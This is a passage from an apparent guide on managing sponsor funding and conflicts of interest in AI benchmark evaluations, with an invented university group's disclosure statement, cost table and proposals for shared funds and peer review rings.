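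Readers can't inspect a hidden test, so they need to know in detail how it was made. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, recommends keeping the questions private but publishing what the benchmark is meant to measure and the evidence that it does. It cites the SAT, an American university admissions test, whose questions are secret but whose specifications and validation studies are public.

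Keeping test questions private doesn't guarantee a more useful score. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, simulated a market of AI companies, customers and regulators. Private test questions brought scores closer to customers' satisfaction on most benchmarks, but further from it on a few. The researchers offer this result as a hypothesis to test, since much of it depends on how they built the simulation.

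NIST offers outsiders a similar service through its AI Technology Evaluation. A university can submit an unreleased dataset and a task, and NIST tests models on it and publishes the results. According to NIST's *FAQs*, the agency protects the data as controlled unclassified information, a government category for sensitive material that isn't secret. The programme began in July 2026 with three tests and results from one model, and it will accept very few others in its first phase. Developers choose whether to submit their models. A small group should apply but can't plan on getting a place.

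### When to turn down the money or the ranking

A group should decline a grant if the sponsor demands secrecy, ownership of the test items or a veto, or ties any payment to the results. Disclosure can't make up for a veto, because readers never see what the sponsor blocked.

The group should also decline money that it couldn't afford to lose. If one ranked company pays more than half of a leaderboard's running costs, the leaderboard would probably close if the company stopped paying, and everyone in the group would know that when writing up the results for the company's model. Half is an arbitrary limit, but it is easier to check than a promise to be careful.

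Sometimes the group should keep the sponsor's funding but not rank models. This might be the right choice if every member has a tie to a ranked company, or if the group can't afford to give the unsponsored models as many attempts as the sponsored ones. It can still publish the tasks and let others produce the scores. Leaving out only the sponsor's model wouldn't be enough, because low scores for its rivals would still help the sponsor.

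A group can also publish scores alone when it lacks the evidence to rank the models. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* recommends that regulators accept "insufficient evidence" as a valid finding, so that a company can't pass an evaluation by withholding information. A benchmark team could report the same finding for a model it couldn't test properly.

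### A model disclosure

Stenstrom and colleagues published an unusually thorough disclosure statement with *IB²*. They report who employed them, who paid for the models, and who controlled the reserve questions, and they note that no vendor had a chance to reply before publication. They also admit that leaving out their employer's products didn't remove their conflict of interest, because they had built the test around those products.

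The shorter example below is for an invented group of one professor and three students. Its benchmark has 400 tasks and ranks ten models, including three from Company A and two from Company B.

> **Funding and interests, updated 1 December 2026.** In September 2026, Company A gave the team API credits with a list value of $25,000. The team has used only $1,800 of them, all for this ranking. The university paid all other costs. Company A had no say in the tasks, settings or scoring. Like every other company, it received the public tasks only when the team tested its models. All companies saw their draft results on the same day and could point out factual errors, but none could delay or change publication. One student has a job offer from Company B and has done no work on tasks, settings or scoring since the first interview on 28 September. Another member rechecked the student's earlier changes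 to the scoring script. No member has had any other money, shares, paid work or gifts from a ranked company in the past 36 months. No member helped to build a ranked model. The team registered its protocol on 7 September, before testing any model, and lists two departures from it. Every model had two attempts at each task, and the score is the average. A second university wrote, keeps and scores 100 of the tasks. A third reran 100 public tasks on four models. Neither has ties to a ranked company. The protocol, the rerun and the corrections log are on the benchmark's website.

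### How the invented group got there

At an average of $1 per attempt, the $25,000 in credits would have paid for about 20 attempts at every task by each of Company A's three models. The group's $7,000 from the university was enough for only two attempts per task by each of the other seven, so the group gave all ten models two attempts.

| Work | Calculation | Cost | Paid from |
|---|---|---|---|
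| Seven unsponsored models, all tasks | 7 × 400 × 2 | $5,600 | University money |
| Company A's models, public tasks | 3 × 300 × 2 | $1,800 | Credits |
| Company A's models, held-out tasks | 3 × 100 × 2 | $600 | University money |
| Outside rerun of four models | 4 × 100 | $400 | University money |

The second university had to pay to run Company A's models on the held-out tasks because the group couldn't transfer its credits. The group spent the remaining $400 of university money on a pilot, testing its scoring script on the same 20 tasks with one model from each company. Testing on only Company A's models would have been free, but the group would then have fitted the script to only their style of answer.

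Replacing the student was harder than replacing the money, because the student had written most of the scoring script. After the first interview, the student wrote an explanation of the script and moved to work on the website. A colleague compared the script's change history with the date of the job application, then re-marked 100 answers without knowing which models had produced them. The student remained an author, and the register will list the job for 36 months.

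The credits mattered much less to the ranking than their list value suggests. The whole evaluation cost $8,400 before the pilot, so another $1,400 from the department would have covered it without Company A. The group could also have given every model only one attempt, which would have cost $4,400 including the rerun. For a model with a 50% chance of solving each task, that would have raised the standard error from about 1.8 points to 2.5.

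For a first release, the group would probably have done better to return the credits and run each model once. If the leading models were only two or three points apart, the second attempt might have been worth the tie to Company A. Either way, the grant would stay in the register, and the student's offer would have needed the same precautions.

### Lost funding, paperwork and expertise

Some companies will take their money elsewhere if a group insists on these terms. The loss should be small for ordinary credits, since the published terms of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't include a veto. It could be serious for a group that wants a company to commission an expensive new benchmark. The group can replace some of the money with public computing if it tests models with public weights, and it can reduce the bill by using fewer tasks. Some benchmarks still won't get built, but a ranking that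 the sponsor can suppress is of little use to anyone else.

The seven minimum safeguards take about 62 hours in the first year, assuming one sponsor agreement and one job offer. That is more than a week and a half of full-time work if one student does it all. Full compliance with the US rules for medical research costs more. The health department estimated that it costs about $70 to review a disclosure and $2,800 to develop a plan for managing a conflict (OMB.report, 2011). A group that can spare only three days should write the protocol and a one-paragraph list of ties, like the statement in *AusClinBench*.

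Company engineers, who often know best how agents fail, may refuse to help if they can't be full partners. The group can still accept tasks from them, label the tasks by employer and publish each company's score with and without those tasks. Engineers can also explain the best settings for their models, as long as every company has the same opportunity. The benchmark is better off if engineers don't decide how to score their own employer's models, and it would lose only the experts who insist on doing so.

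In the coin-jar experiments, advisers who disclosed a conflict gave more biased advice. A professor who has published a thorough register might likewise feel entitled to give a sponsor the benefit of the doubt. The register therefore comes fourth in the table, behind rules that limit what the professor can do. Advisers in the experiments could suggest any figure they liked. A team with a registered scoring rule and an outside rerun has less freedom, though it could still choose tasks that suit the sponsor.

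### What one group can't do alone

No university group can change who pays for AI evaluation. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) propose that leading AI companies pay into a common fund, perhaps 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, which they estimate at about $10 million to $50 million per company. An independent nonprofit would run the fund and use it to choose and pay assessors, who would switch to assessing a different company after a set period. A $10 million contribution would pay for 250 evaluations at the price of HAL's.

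Under this plan, no single company could punish an assessor by withholding its next contract. Assessors would still depend on the industry, and companies that all disliked a certain kind of test could agree to contribute less. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, recruit the first members and provide the first money, which would give the companies influence from the start. The fund is meant for risk assessments, so university benchmarks would need a reserved share of it.

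The clearinghouse that the Federation of American Scientists proposes would not only assign auditors to companies but also accredit them and fund their work through industry fees. But the fees would be optional, so a company that expected a bad report could stay out. The memo argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have exposed federal agencies to more partisan influence, yet it relies on a federal body to protect auditors from pressure. It also calls for Congress to act, which could take years. A professor with three students might struggle to meet an accreditation standard designed for auditing firms.

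Universities could start a shared review without waiting for either plan. For example, five benchmark groups could form a ring in which each reviews the next once a year. The reviewers would check the register against the group's papers, check the protocol against the published results, and re-mark 100 answers. Each review might take 15 hours. Trading favours would be harder because no two groups would review each other. Reviewers could publish their findings, though they couldn't punish anyone.

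The five groups might all depend on the same company, and their professors would probably know one another. They could reduce their dependence by asking companies to put credits into a joint pool, which a university office with no benchmark of its own would divide among them. A company could still stop contributing, but it couldn't cut off only the group that ranked its model last.
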